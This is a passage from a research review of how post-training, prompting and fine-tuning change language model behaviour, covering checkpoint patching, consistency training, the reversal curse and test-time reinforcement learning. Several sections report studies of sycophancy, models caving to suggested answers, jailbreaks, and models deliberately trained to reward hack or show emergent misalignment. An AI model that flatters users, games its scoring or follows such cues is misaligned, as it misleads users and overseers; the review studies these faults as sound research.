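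On the textbook summaries, Apertus's sensitivity fell from 0.43 before SFT to −0.04 after it. A hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model scored 0.59. The reverse hybrid, with only its first 8 layers from the SFT model, scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, taking the first 6 layers from the SFT model was enough to produce the full loss of sensitivity, and taking the first 16 from the base model was enough to remove it.

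Laubrock also tested the read-out in the narrow sense by combining all the layers of one version with the final normalisation and output head of the other. Other hybrids exchanged only the input embedding. Across both kinds, sensitivity stayed within 0.05 of the original in 15 of 16 cases and differed by 0.12 in the remaining one. The output head therefore explains very little of the change.

Stitching shows which weights can transfer the difference to another network, but not where the network computes it. The Apertus hybrids were better or worse than both source models, so combining the parts itself had effects. On the chats, using base layers early in the network removed most or all of the effect of SFT, but early SFT layers alone did not produce it.

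Activation patching can show where in the prompt the difference is. Laubrock used it between checkpoints as follows:

1. Run one version of the model on a prompt and save its hidden states after a chosen layer.
2. Run the other version on the same prompt up to that layer.
3. Replace its states at some positions, such as those of the text or those of the question after it, with the saved ones.
4. Let the second version finish with its own remaining layers, and measure its sensitivity.

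After layer 16, replacing the states of the text made almost no difference. Giving the Apertus SFT model the base model's states for the text changed its sensitivity only from −0.04 to −0.11. Giving it the base model's states for the question and the answer cue raised its sensitivity to 0.41, close to the base model's 0.43. When the base model was given the SFT model's states for the question and the answer cue, its sensitivity fell to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

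In the lower half of the network, at layers 2 to 12, the states of the text carried 22 to 46 percent of the difference into the Apertus base model, but none of it in OLMo 2. The instruction before the text carried some of the difference in both models. From layer 14 onward, the difference was in the positions after the text. On the chats, the answer cue accounted for more of it than the words of the question.

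This places the change in the read-out, broadly defined. Some weights in early layers alter how later positions use the text. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a similarly selective change in Llama-3.1-8B, where post-training barely changed the attention heads that retrieve the answer but amplified the components that carry a user's stated opinion.

Probe results mostly support this account. A probe trained on one version worked almost as well on the other at the positions of the text, but at the last position it lost 0.7 to 1.9 in sensitivity in the upper layers. A probe can fail on a later version simply because the information has moved to other directions. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that as a model was trained on code, an old probe's accuracy fell from 86 to 71 percent, while a newly trained one still reached 79. But in four of Laubrock's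 six model families, even new probes did worse at the last position on at least one kind of text. In those models, less of the information may also have reached the last position, where the answer forms.

### A read-out that post-training repaired

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock tested 748 public pairs of one true and one false statement. Probes separated true from false perfectly in every base model, for a $d'$ of 4.54, the highest value the test could measure. The answers of the OLMo 2 base model reached only 0.80, and those of Apertus scored −0.88, meaning that they tended to rank false statements above true ones. Both models almost always answered "False".

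After SFT, OLMo 2 reached 3.36 and Apertus 4.54. Both Gemma models also improved greatly, although their base versions rarely gave either of the two expected answers. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already scored 4.54, and post-training lowered OLMo 3 to 3.80.

The base models' representations may help explain what went wrong. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, a probe trained on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" ranked false negated statements above true ones. Its direction apparently reflected whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". After SFT, a probe trained the same way ranked the negated statements correctly.

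Stitching located this repair mainly in layers 9 to 16, and patching showed that it worked differently in the two models. In OLMo 2, patching the SFT model's states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82 percent of the repair, so the base model's upper layers could already use a better representation of negation. In Apertus, patching the statement's states transferred at most 23 percent, while patching the states after the statement transferred 96 percent by layer 10. These results only partly support the superficial alignment hypothesis, because fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement as well as how it answers.

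The training data may explain why one judgment improved and the other got worse. The SFT data for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, and Laubrock found none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. A keyword search can miss examples, though, and a correlation in two datasets doesn't show that these requests caused the improvement.

### Two thousand labels

To test the effect of training data directly, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and, in some versions, 1,994 added judgments of whether German news texts were by a human or an AI. One version had correct labels and another had random ones. In a third, the labels followed a stereotype that formal writing is by AI. These are the resulting sensitivities:

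| Test texts | No added judgments | Random labels | Stereotype | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts of the same kind | −0.30 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.35 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 1.39 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.29 | −0.58 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, even though other models had written the AI texts in those sets. The same training made its answers on the chats worse than chance. Training used LoRA on the attention and feed-forward layers and did not change the output head, so the existing head could express the judgment in either direction.

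The likely reason is that the model learned to use the features that distinguish AI from human news, which indicate the opposite in chats. Laubrock tested this by scoring each chat message with a probe trained on news in the base model. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for the model trained on random labels. Classifiers using only words or short strings of characters predicted the answers less well, at 0.32 and 0.43. Fine-tuning apparently connected the answer to a signal already in the base model.

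A weight update can therefore set the read-out in the wrong direction even when every label is correct. Testing on new texts of the same kind wouldn't reveal the fault, since the model scored 4.28 on those. But the study doesn't explain the original decline. Training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce it, perhaps because they made up only 2 percent of the official data.

### Better traces or better readers

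All of these models answered immediately. When a model writes a trace first, post-training can also change the text its final answer depends on. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied this in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The task was to add numbers of up to six digits, where the intermediate results include the carries between columns.

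A better score after reinforcement learning could mean that the model writes better traces or that it makes better use of them. Dalton separated the two with a crossover design. Each of the three checkpoints wrote a trace for the same 77 problems, and every checkpoint then completed the answer from every trace, as though it had written that trace itself. The three were about equally accurate when given the same traces, but all of them did better with traces from the reinforcement-learning checkpoint. A second test on 100 shorter sums gives the percentages of correct answers for two of the checkpoints:

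| Author of the trace | SFT checkpoint answers | Reinforcement-learning checkpoint answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 89 | 91 |
| Reinforcement-learning checkpoint | 96 | 95 |

The older SFT checkpoint gained the benefit of the extra training from the text of the later checkpoint's traces, with no change to its weights. The benefit may be mostly that those traces contain more correct results to copy. The SFT traces ended in the right answer on 90 of the 100 problems and the later checkpoint's traces on 97, almost the same as the scores in the table. On ten problems, the SFT trace was wrong although both checkpoints could solve the sum without it. Given the wrong trace, the SFT checkpoint repeated the error all ten times and the later checkpoint seven times.

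The two checkpoints got 99 and 98 percent of these sums right without a reasoning trace. When Dalton cut the traces off two-thirds of the way through and asked for the answer, accuracy was only 17 to 22 percent. The unfinished working evidently kept both models from giving answers they could otherwise give.

The two checkpoints looked much alike internally. At the end of the prompt, probes identified whether a column received a carry with 71 percent accuracy after SFT and 74 percent after reinforcement learning, compared with 57 percent for always guessing the more common case. Dalton also tried to change the carry in the hidden states to see whether the answer changed to match. The most successful method produced the expected answer in 1.6 percent of cases for the SFT checkpoint and 12.5 percent for the reinforcement learning checkpoint, so the probes may not have found the information that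 the models use.

Written carries had a clearer effect. Dalton had both checkpoints continue traces begun by the reinforcement-learning checkpoint, while blocking attention to the statement that produced a carry and the statement that used it. Accuracy fell from 93 to 54 percent for the reinforcement-learning checkpoint and from 93 to 57 percent for the SFT checkpoint. Blocking two random statements instead reduced accuracy to 79 and 89 percent, respectively. The SFT checkpoint thus depended on written carries at least as much as the reinforcement-learning checkpoint did. This fits the crossover result that the two differ more in what they write than in how they use it.

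Dalton counted only traces that finished, which favours the reinforcement-learning checkpoint because it often never stopped writing on longer sums. On problems where both the direct answers and the traces finished, traces raised accuracy by 6.2 points for the reinforcement-learning checkpoint and 5.0 points for the SFT checkpoint. These gains did not differ significantly when compared directly on the same problems.

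## Which failures persist under prompting and yield to training?

A fair comparison would test a prompt and a weight update on the same failure in the same model, using the same examples. Hardly any studies do this. Most compare one form of training with another, so the evidence for or against prompting often comes from a side experiment.

### When the user suggests an answer

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that an irrelevant feature of a prompt can sway both a model's answer and its reasoning trace. When every worked example in the prompt had (A) as its answer, models wrote traces arguing for (A) on the next question too.

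A remark such as "I think the answer is (B)" has a similar effect. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo a question about oil spills. With no suggestion, the model reasoned that spills reduce the supply of nutrients, but when the prompt suggested another option, it argued that the oil breaks down and adds nutrients. The researchers checked 1,040 answers that followed various cues, and the written reasoning almost never mentioned the cue.

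Chain-of-thought prompting offers little protection against a suggestion in the prompt because every position in the trace can attend to it. Self-consistency voting has the same weakness because every sample starts from the same prompt.

Chua and colleagues removed much of the effect by fine-tuning the model on its own responses:

1. Ask a question without a suggestion and save the model's trace and answer.
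2. Add a suggestion for a randomly chosen option to the question.
3. Train the model to give the saved response to the altered question.

This training requires no correct answers. The suggested option is random and therefore sometimes right, so the model learns to ignore suggestions instead of contradicting them.

They trained on this one kind of cue and tested nine, always with step-by-step reasoning and on new datasets. The table shows how much each cue increased the rate, in percentage points, at which the model chose the wrong answer the cue pointed to. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control is a copy of the model trained on the same number of tokens, using its own responses to unaltered questions.

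| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square next to a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

Across the eight cues left out of training, the average fell from 43 to 27 points, compared with 38 for the control. The order of the options still mattered as much as before. Options always come in some order, so there is no cue-free version of the question from which to take training responses for that bias.

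The prompt with the wrong label included an instruction to ignore incorrect labels, and the prompt with the argument included a note that the user didn't know whether it was correct. Despite these warnings, the model often followed the cues. This is the study's closest test of prompting as a remedy, but it didn't include the same prompts without the warnings, so the warnings may have helped somewhat.

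The training responses come from the same model, prompted without the suggestion. Anyone who knew which sentence contained the suggestion could therefore produce them by deleting it, with no training. The weight update makes the model respond as though the suggestion had been deleted, so it can't fix answers that the model gets wrong even without the suggestion.

Training had some drawbacks. Accuracy on ordinary questions was 61.5 percent after training, compared with 62.9 before and 61.1 for the control. On tasks where the instructions require the model to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4 to 45.0 percent. The model remained just as sensitive to paraphrases of the same question.

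### Training the states instead of the words

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to newer Google models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, and added a version that trains hidden states. To test the idea without training, they first ran Gemma 2 2B on a prompt with a misleading suggestion but copied in the hidden states from the same prompt without it. The model resisted the suggestion 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent. Copying the states at only one layer gave 65 percent. So the weights that produce the response work well enough on most of these questions when the prompt's hidden states are right.

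The training then teaches the model to produce those states itself. For each token position $t$ after the cue and each layer $\ell$, it minimises the average of

$$\lVert h_{t,\ell}(\text{with cue}) - h^{0}_{t,\ell}(\text{without cue}) \rVert^2,$$

where $h^0$ is the state in the original model, which stays fixed as the target. No response enters into this loss. Even so, it reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, about as well as training on responses did, in Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off. Training on responses worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request.

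Fine-tuning on old responses by GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than fine-tuning on the model's own responses, except for one tie on sycophancy. All the baselines were forms of training, so the study doesn't show what a well-chosen instruction would have achieved.

### When reasoning helps against a cue

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tests how reasoning affects caving, in which a model that answers a question correctly switches to a wrong option once a cue points to it. Tulu-3-8B, an open model based on Llama 3.1, answered questions with the cue "I think the answer is X", either immediately or after reasoning. The paper pools results from two of the model's post-training checkpoints and includes only questions that the model answered correctly both ways without the cue.

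| Questions | Caving, direct answer | Caving after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 84% | 10% |
| Knowledge | 92% | 64% |

An arithmetic question contains everything the model needs to work out the answer again, and the model can use the result to reject a suggested answer. A knowledge question contains much less to reason from, so the model can easily end up justifying the suggestion. After the final reinforcement-learning stage, reasoning reduced how often the model gave in to the suggestion from 90 to 1 percent on arithmetic, but only from 96 to 65 percent on knowledge questions.

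Telling the model to distrust the user's suggested answer may not help much. Gemma-2-2b chose the suggested option on 71 percent of questions even when the user claimed to know nothing about the topic and to be almost certainly wrong, compared with 14 percent when there was no suggestion.

Four kinds of cue appear to act through the same part of the network. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Gupta and colleagues replaced the outputs of eight attention heads at the answer position with those from a run without the cue. This reversed 69 to 92 percent of the answers that the cue had switched, while doing the same with eight random heads reversed at most 8 percent. This overlap may explain why training against one cue helps against others, though nobody has examined these heads before and after consistency training.

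Prompts and weight updates can also turn this mechanism on. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B rarely follows cues when the prompt is in chat format. Gupta and colleagues selected questions on which a post-trained model gives in to the cue, then measured how often the base model gave the suggested wrong answer. Placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the rate from 22 to 69 percent. Fine-tuning on 200 ordinary assistant replies without cues raised it to between 86 and 94 percent. Adding one fixed vector to the state at layer 12 had a similar effect. On a set of 120 questions, the rate was 87 percent with the vector and 78 percent with the fully fine-tuned model.

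These are different ways of causing the failure, so they provide little evidence about which remedy would be best. The base model also hardly answers multiple-choice questions in chat format, so much of the increase comes from it starting to answer them at all. In plain text, it caved on 75 percent of questions, compared with 58 percent for Meta's post-trained version.

A fix that targets the cue can also remove useful information. Reducing attention to the cue to a tenth of its normal weight in Gemma-2-2b removed 75 percent of the caving that a wrong suggestion caused and 76 percent of the accuracy that a right suggestion added. Consistency training presumably has a similar drawback, because it teaches the model to ignore suggestions, right or wrong.

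### A computation that stops after three lines

A model can usually give the correct answer to a cued question, but *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) studies a failure where it can't. Models read short programs such as "K = apple, B = K, D = B" and had to give the value of D. Each program mixed two or three such chains, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating the only noun. The longest chains that thirteen base models could follow with at least 80 percent accuracy were only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. With three chains per program, Qwen3-8B chose the right noun 83.5 percent of the time when chains had three lines and 41.5 percent when they had five. Guessing would give 33 percent.

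Using probes on Qwen3-8B, Jin and colleagues could decode which chain a line belonged to only as far as the fourth line. For longer chains, the model apparently had not computed a finished answer that a better output head could have read out.

Their repair inserts a small trained map before layer 14 and leaves every original weight unchanged. It replaces the hidden state $h$ at each position with

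$$s\,h + BAh,$$

where $A$ reduces the 4,096 numbers of the state to eight, $B$ expands them again, and $s$ is a single number close to 1. This adds 65,537 trained values, less than 0.01 percent of the model. With two chains of 24 lines each, accuracy rose from 15.5 to 99 percent, and a version trained on longer programs could follow 50 lines. The model's predictions on ordinary text barely changed.

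Part of this gain came from learning the answer format. The test counted an answer as right only if the correct noun outscored every other token in the vocabulary, and the unchanged model often didn't rank either noun first. The same kind of map raised accuracy from 17.5 to 54.5 percent at layer 26, about what guessing between the two nouns would give, and to 96.5 percent at layer 14. So about 37 points came from learning to answer with one of the two nouns, and another 42 came from following the chain.

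The map works on one position at a time, so it can't follow a chain by itself. It changes what the existing attention heads in the middle layers do. Each line picks up names from earlier lines, and with the map this continues far enough for Qwen3-8B to place all 16 lines of a test program in the right chain by layer 22. Blocking attention in layers 14 to 22 from each line to the line it refers to lowered accuracy to about 50 percent. Doing the same in layers 23 to 29 had almost no effect.

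In the regime that Villuri and colleagues call absence, a weight change can therefore help, and so can a written trace. A small change early enough in the network makes the later layers compute an answer that was previously missing. But the change has to be in the right layer. Moving the map from layer 20 to layer 21 cut the length of chain the model could follow from 20.5 to 5.2 lines.

Jin and colleagues put four solved programs in the prompt of Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times. Accuracy on one-line programs rose from 3 to 100 percent because the model learned the answer format, but it still couldn't follow programs longer than about three lines. The examples didn't have the same effect as the trained map, but the comparison is uneven because the map was trained on 19,200 programs.

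The experiments didn't test whether a written trace solves the task. It probably would, because a model that writes "D is B, B is K, K is apple" needs only one lookup per step, and Qwen3-8B made no errors on chains of one line. But if each lookup in a long program were right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, a trace of 24 lookups would be right only 79 percent of the time. The trained map gets 99 percent in a single pass, writing only the answer.

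### A soft prompt against LoRA

In the same study, Jin and colleagues trained a soft prompt of 16 vectors and a LoRA map on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Both had about 32,800 trained values, which makes this the closest match between a prompt and a weight change in any of these studies. They also trained a fixed vector, with about 2,000 values, to add to the hidden state at an early layer. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers by Ouro-1.4B on 300 questions:

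| Runs through the layers | Unchanged | Soft prompt | Fixed vector | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.3 | 47.7 |
| 4 | 48.3 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 60.0 |
| 8 | 43.3 | 47.6 | 52.6 | 55.3 |

LoRA beat the soft prompt every time, by 5 to 14 points. But with four runs, the number used in Ouro's original training, adding one fixed vector worked just as well as LoRA. Much of this failure can therefore be corrected by shifting every state in the same direction, and the soft prompt evidently didn't produce the right shift. On the long chains, however, LoRA helped much more than the fixed vector. With four runs, the unchanged model followed 2.5 lines, compared with 7.1 with the fixed vector and 26.7 with LoRA.

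Part of the gain on MuSiQue again comes from the format of the answers, since a score that gives partial credit improved less. But in Qwen3-8B, the same kind of map trained on single-step questions didn't help, so format can't explain the whole gain there.

### Facts stored in one direction

A model can also have a fact in its weights but be unable to use it to answer a particular question. Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the best-known case in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), where they fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as that a named person composed a certain piece of music. The models could complete the sentence from the name, but when asked who composed the piece, they gave the right name no more probability than a random one. When the sentence was in the prompt, they could answer in either direction.

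The difference comes from how training works. Training a model to predict the next token in "A is B" adjusts its weights to produce B after A, but does not reward producing A after B. When both names are in the prompt, the model can use attention to connect them in either direction.

In the knowledge manipulation part of their *Physics of Language Models* series (2023), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li tested which operations on stored facts improve when a model writes out a trace. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies. The models were good at retrieving a fact, such as a person's date of birth, but bad at even simple judgments about it, such as whether the month was even-numbered. Writing the fact down first solved this, provided that the training had included such traces. Searching in reverse, from the details to the name, failed almost completely with every prompt, including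 CoT, but worked when the training texts gave the details before the name.

A trace helps with the judgment because it starts with a retrieval that the model can already do, but reverse search has no such first step. With real people, a model can sometimes list likely names and check each one in the forward direction, but this works only if the right name is on the list. Olga Golovneva and colleagues (2024) greatly reduced the problem by also training models on texts with the word order reversed and names kept intact.

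### What a vision model sees and doesn't use

Models that take images can fail in a similar way. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), Stephanie Fu and colleagues compared such models with their own visual encoders, which turn images into vectors. On tasks such as judging depth or matching points between two pictures, standard methods applied directly to the encoder did far better than the full model, which often performed close to chance. The visual information was still present in the language model's layers.

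Trained prompt vectors brought only small gains. Fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning any other component tested, which suggests that the fault lies mainly in how the language model uses the visual information. As with the soft prompt on MuSiQue, these results don't rule out that prompting the model to describe the picture step by step might help. That would work only if the model could put the relevant detail into words, and depth or the exact position of a point is hard to describe.

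### A few survey answers instead of training

Sometimes a correction outside the network helps a lot. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to predict how people answer survey questions, such as what share trust vaccines "a lot" or "not much". They scored each prediction from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the real distribution of answers.

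Their correction is a regression on the model's outputs. It takes the share that the model assigns to an option and predicts the share of people who chose it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. One to ten survey distributions were usually enough to fit it. These are average scores for five of the models on three surveys:

| How the researchers obtained the prediction | Plain prompt | Prompt naming the group | Plain prompt, then regression |
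|---|---|---|---|
| Five sampled answers | 64.0 | 64.0 | 84.6 |
| Percentages stated by the model | 80.1 | 81.1 | 85.1 |

Telling the model which group to imitate made little difference on average. Asking for percentages instead of single answers gained 16 points, which was most of the improvement from the regression. Part of that gain comes from the small number of samples, because five single answers can only give shares in steps of 20 percent.

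The regression may have learned less than its score suggests. On one of the surveys, 9 of the 15 combinations of model and method scored exactly 80.3, which would be a strange coincidence unless the regression gave every option the same share regardless of the model's predictions. An even split apparently scores about 80 on that survey, so in these cases the correction probably replaced the model's predictions instead of calibrating them. Kambhatla and colleagues also found that the regression tended to help groups the model had predicted badly and to hurt some it had predicted well, as one would expect if it pulls everything towards the middle.

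They didn't fine-tune any model, so the study can't show that calibration matches training.

### Sorting the failures

One way to sort these failures is by whether the same weights give the right answer under some prompt that doesn't contain that answer. For suggested answers, they usually do once the suggestion is removed. They probably do for long chains of references too, if the model writes out each step, as chat models did when they listed items before counting them. Training is still useful in these cases because it protects the model from cues that nobody has noticed or lets it answer without writing a trace.

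Reverse search is different because prompts worked only when they supplied the fact itself, so the model needs other training data. The visual tasks may belong in the same category, but the only evidence against prompting there is the poor performance of trained prompt vectors. Those vectors also did badly on MuSiQue, where a single vector added inside the network did well. The authorship judgments fall in between, since examples in the prompt improved the answers but did not close the gap that post-training had created.

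Several of these failures may look more resistant to prompting than they are, because the models saw far more data in training than in the prompts. Chua and colleagues trained on 10,000 altered questions and Jin and colleagues on nearly 20,000 programs, while the prompts contained only a warning or four solved examples. None of these studies put hundreds of examples in a prompt and then fine-tuned the same model on the same examples.

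## What is gained and lost when reasoning and voting are trained into the weights?

With chain-of-thought prompting and voting, the model has to write a reasoning trace, or dozens of them, for every new question. Developers can instead train the model on the answers these methods produce. It then gives better answers without the prompt or the vote, but it also learns the errors in its training data, and the training can change other behaviour unintentionally.

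### From voted traces to training data

Jiaxin Huang and colleagues described the basic recipe in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022):

1. Sample many traces for each question in a set without answers.
2. Treat the most common final answer as the correct one.
3. Keep the traces that end in that answer and discard the rest.
4. Fine-tune the model on the traces that remain.

"Large Language Models Can Self-Improve" fine-tuned PaLM-540B, a model also used in the first self-consistency experiments. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a single trace rose from 56.5 to 73.5 percent, almost matching the 74.4 percent that voting had reached before fine-tuning. Voting over the fine-tuned model's traces reached 82.1 percent.

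Distillation into direct answers drops the trace and trains the model on the question followed immediately by the voted answer. Ping Yu and colleagues tried this in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024). It worked for some prompting methods, such as having the model rephrase the question first, but not for chain-of-thought on GSM8K. This fits the theory that chain-of-thought helps by adding serial computation, because the distilled model has to do in one pass through its layers what the trace spread over hundreds of passes.

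A more gradual method works better. Yuntian Deng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on full reasoning traces, then removed the steps little by little so the models learned to answer without them. GPT-2 Small, with only 12 layers, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy without writing any steps. Mistral 7B answered more than half of the GSM8K problems directly.

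### A reward for agreeing with the majority

Reinforcement learning can use the vote as its reward. In Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, the model writes 64 answers to a question. A program gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the most common one and 0 to the others. Training on 32 of the 64 then makes the rewarded traces more likely. The updated model votes again in the next round, so the labels can change as it learns. The method trains on the test questions themselves, but without their answers. These are accuracies in percent before and after:

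| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Some of the gain probably comes from learning to finish an answer properly. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy rose from 26 to 71 percent while its average answer shrank from 2,339 to 624 tokens. The original model may often have kept generating until it reached the 3,072-token limit.

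More surprisingly, the trained models did better than voting had before training. Single answers from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate on every benchmark than a vote over 64 answers from the original model. Zuo and colleagues explain this partly by the accuracy of the rewards. On AIME 2024, the vote initially found the right answer to only 37 percent of the questions, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. Even when the vote chose a wrong answer as the label, most wrong answers differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0.

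That 92 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because the model was right about 13 percent of the time. A program that gave every answer a reward of 0 would have been correct for about 87 percent of answers. When the label is wrong, every answer that earns a reward is also wrong.

A better explanation may be that learning carries over between questions. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on six problems for which its highest-rewarded answer was mostly wrong. The reward was the model's own confidence instead of a vote. The model still went from wrong to right on two problems it had not been trained on. Training can apparently strengthen general habits that help on other questions, even as it reinforces a wrong answer to the question being trained on.

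### Why the majority answer takes over

For a single question, the effect of a majority reward follows from a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. He and colleagues show that the best policy under this reward gives the majority answer the probability

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}.$$

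Each complete round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 45 percent, the right one 35 percent, and all others 20 percent together. With $\beta = 1$, the wrong answer rises to 69 percent after one round and 94 percent after three, while the right one falls to 20 percent and then below 4 percent. If the right answer had been the most likely one, at 40 percent, three rounds would have raised it to 93 percent.

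Each step of real training moves only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still converges to 1 if it remains the majority answer and gains probability at every step. The first condition fails if learning from other questions changes the majority answer. When they trained on 25 problems one at a time, again with a confidence reward, the model's greedy answer changed from wrong to right or right to wrong on only three. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in its original answer.

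More votes don't prevent this, because they only make the label more likely to match the model's most probable answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, point out that we generally can't tell whether that answer is wrong without outside information.

A model's answers may be almost unanimous and still wrong, so the stricter rules in *What If Consensus Lies?* for when a majority counts can't solve the whole problem. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a better source of correction because it checks the most common answer with tools before rewarding it.

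He et al. also found that during prolonged training on many questions, accuracy first rises and then falls while the model's agreement with itself keeps increasing. Even with their most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer to every question.

Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. With two possible answers and three votes, the average push on the logit of an answer with probability $p$ is

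$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This is positive above 50 percent and negative below it, so training moves each question towards the answer the model already gives more often. But all the questions share the network's weights, and changing some of those weights moves every answer in the same direction. In a model of $N$ questions, each question's own parameter receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, while a shared parameter receives the signal from all of them. With more questions, each takes longer to settle, so a small shared bias has more time to grow and override the answers the model initially favoured on individual questions.

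Ding calculates that the number of questions at which the collapse happens is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the coupling between them, so doubling the coupling cuts that number to about a quarter. In a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The end state looks much like Qwen3-0.6B's constant answer of YES. But the theory predicted individual runs of the small transformer poorly, so its formula can't be used to estimate a safe number of questions for a real language model.

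### Consistent and wrong

Votes are one way of training a model to agree with itself. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven others. They first fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults:

- reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored
- emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad advice leads to harmful behaviour more generally
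- reliance on a spurious feature, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambience
- sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong calculation

They then applied a consistency method and measured the fault again. Five of the methods train the model on its own answers after these have been, for example, selected by confidence or revised. The other two are consistency training methods, one from Chua and colleagues that uses responses and one from Irpan and colleagues that uses hidden states. The table covers more than 600 runs and shows the percentage in which the fault became rarer.

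| Fault | All seven methods | Training on responses | Training on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63 | 95 | 100 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72 | 95 | 95 |
| Spurious feature | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| Sycophancy | 25 | 35 | 10 |

In Africa and Mani's experiments, training on hidden states cut reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points but increased sycophancy by 19. Irpan and colleagues had found that the same method reduced sycophancy. The results differ because the models started out differently. Irpan's models mostly answered honestly once the user's suggestion was removed, so those answers made good training targets. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic and often gave sycophantic answers even to the supposedly clean prompts.

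Selecting among answers seems to make sycophancy worse. When Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on a single greedy answer per question, without selecting or revising anything, sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points, whereas training on self-revised answers raised it by 7.8 points. Training on the greedy answers still reduced reward hacking in 70 percent of runs. They suspect that reward hacking is easy to disrupt because it takes many forms, while agreeing with the user is one stable habit.

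Majority voting was not among the seven methods, but it should have the same weakness, because a fault that appears in most samples becomes the label. The risk also depends on earlier training. Consistency methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and left it about the same in the instruction-tuned version.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, nevertheless argue for much more training of this general kind. They use "self-consistency" in a wider sense than voting, for any required relation between a model's answers to related inputs. A function $\phi$ scores whether a set of answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ fits together, and training raises its average,

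$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, \dots, x_n, y_1, \dots, y_n)\big].$$

For sycophancy, the inputs are the same question with different opinions from the user, and $\phi$ penalises answers that differ. For factual knowledge, $\phi$ penalises a model that accepts both a fact and a statement contradicting it. Ordinary training scores one answer at a time, so it can't detect either failure. Checking that two answers agree is also often easier than knowing which one is right.

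The last point is also the proposal's weakness, since two answers can agree and both be wrong. Pres and colleagues cite Africa and Mani's result and acknowledge that a model could satisfy $\phi$ in useless ways, for example by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They therefore recommend combining the consistency score with ordinary training on correct or helpful answers. Their paper is an argument with case studies and doesn't test whether this combination avoids entrenchment.

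### Aligning the states behind verified answers

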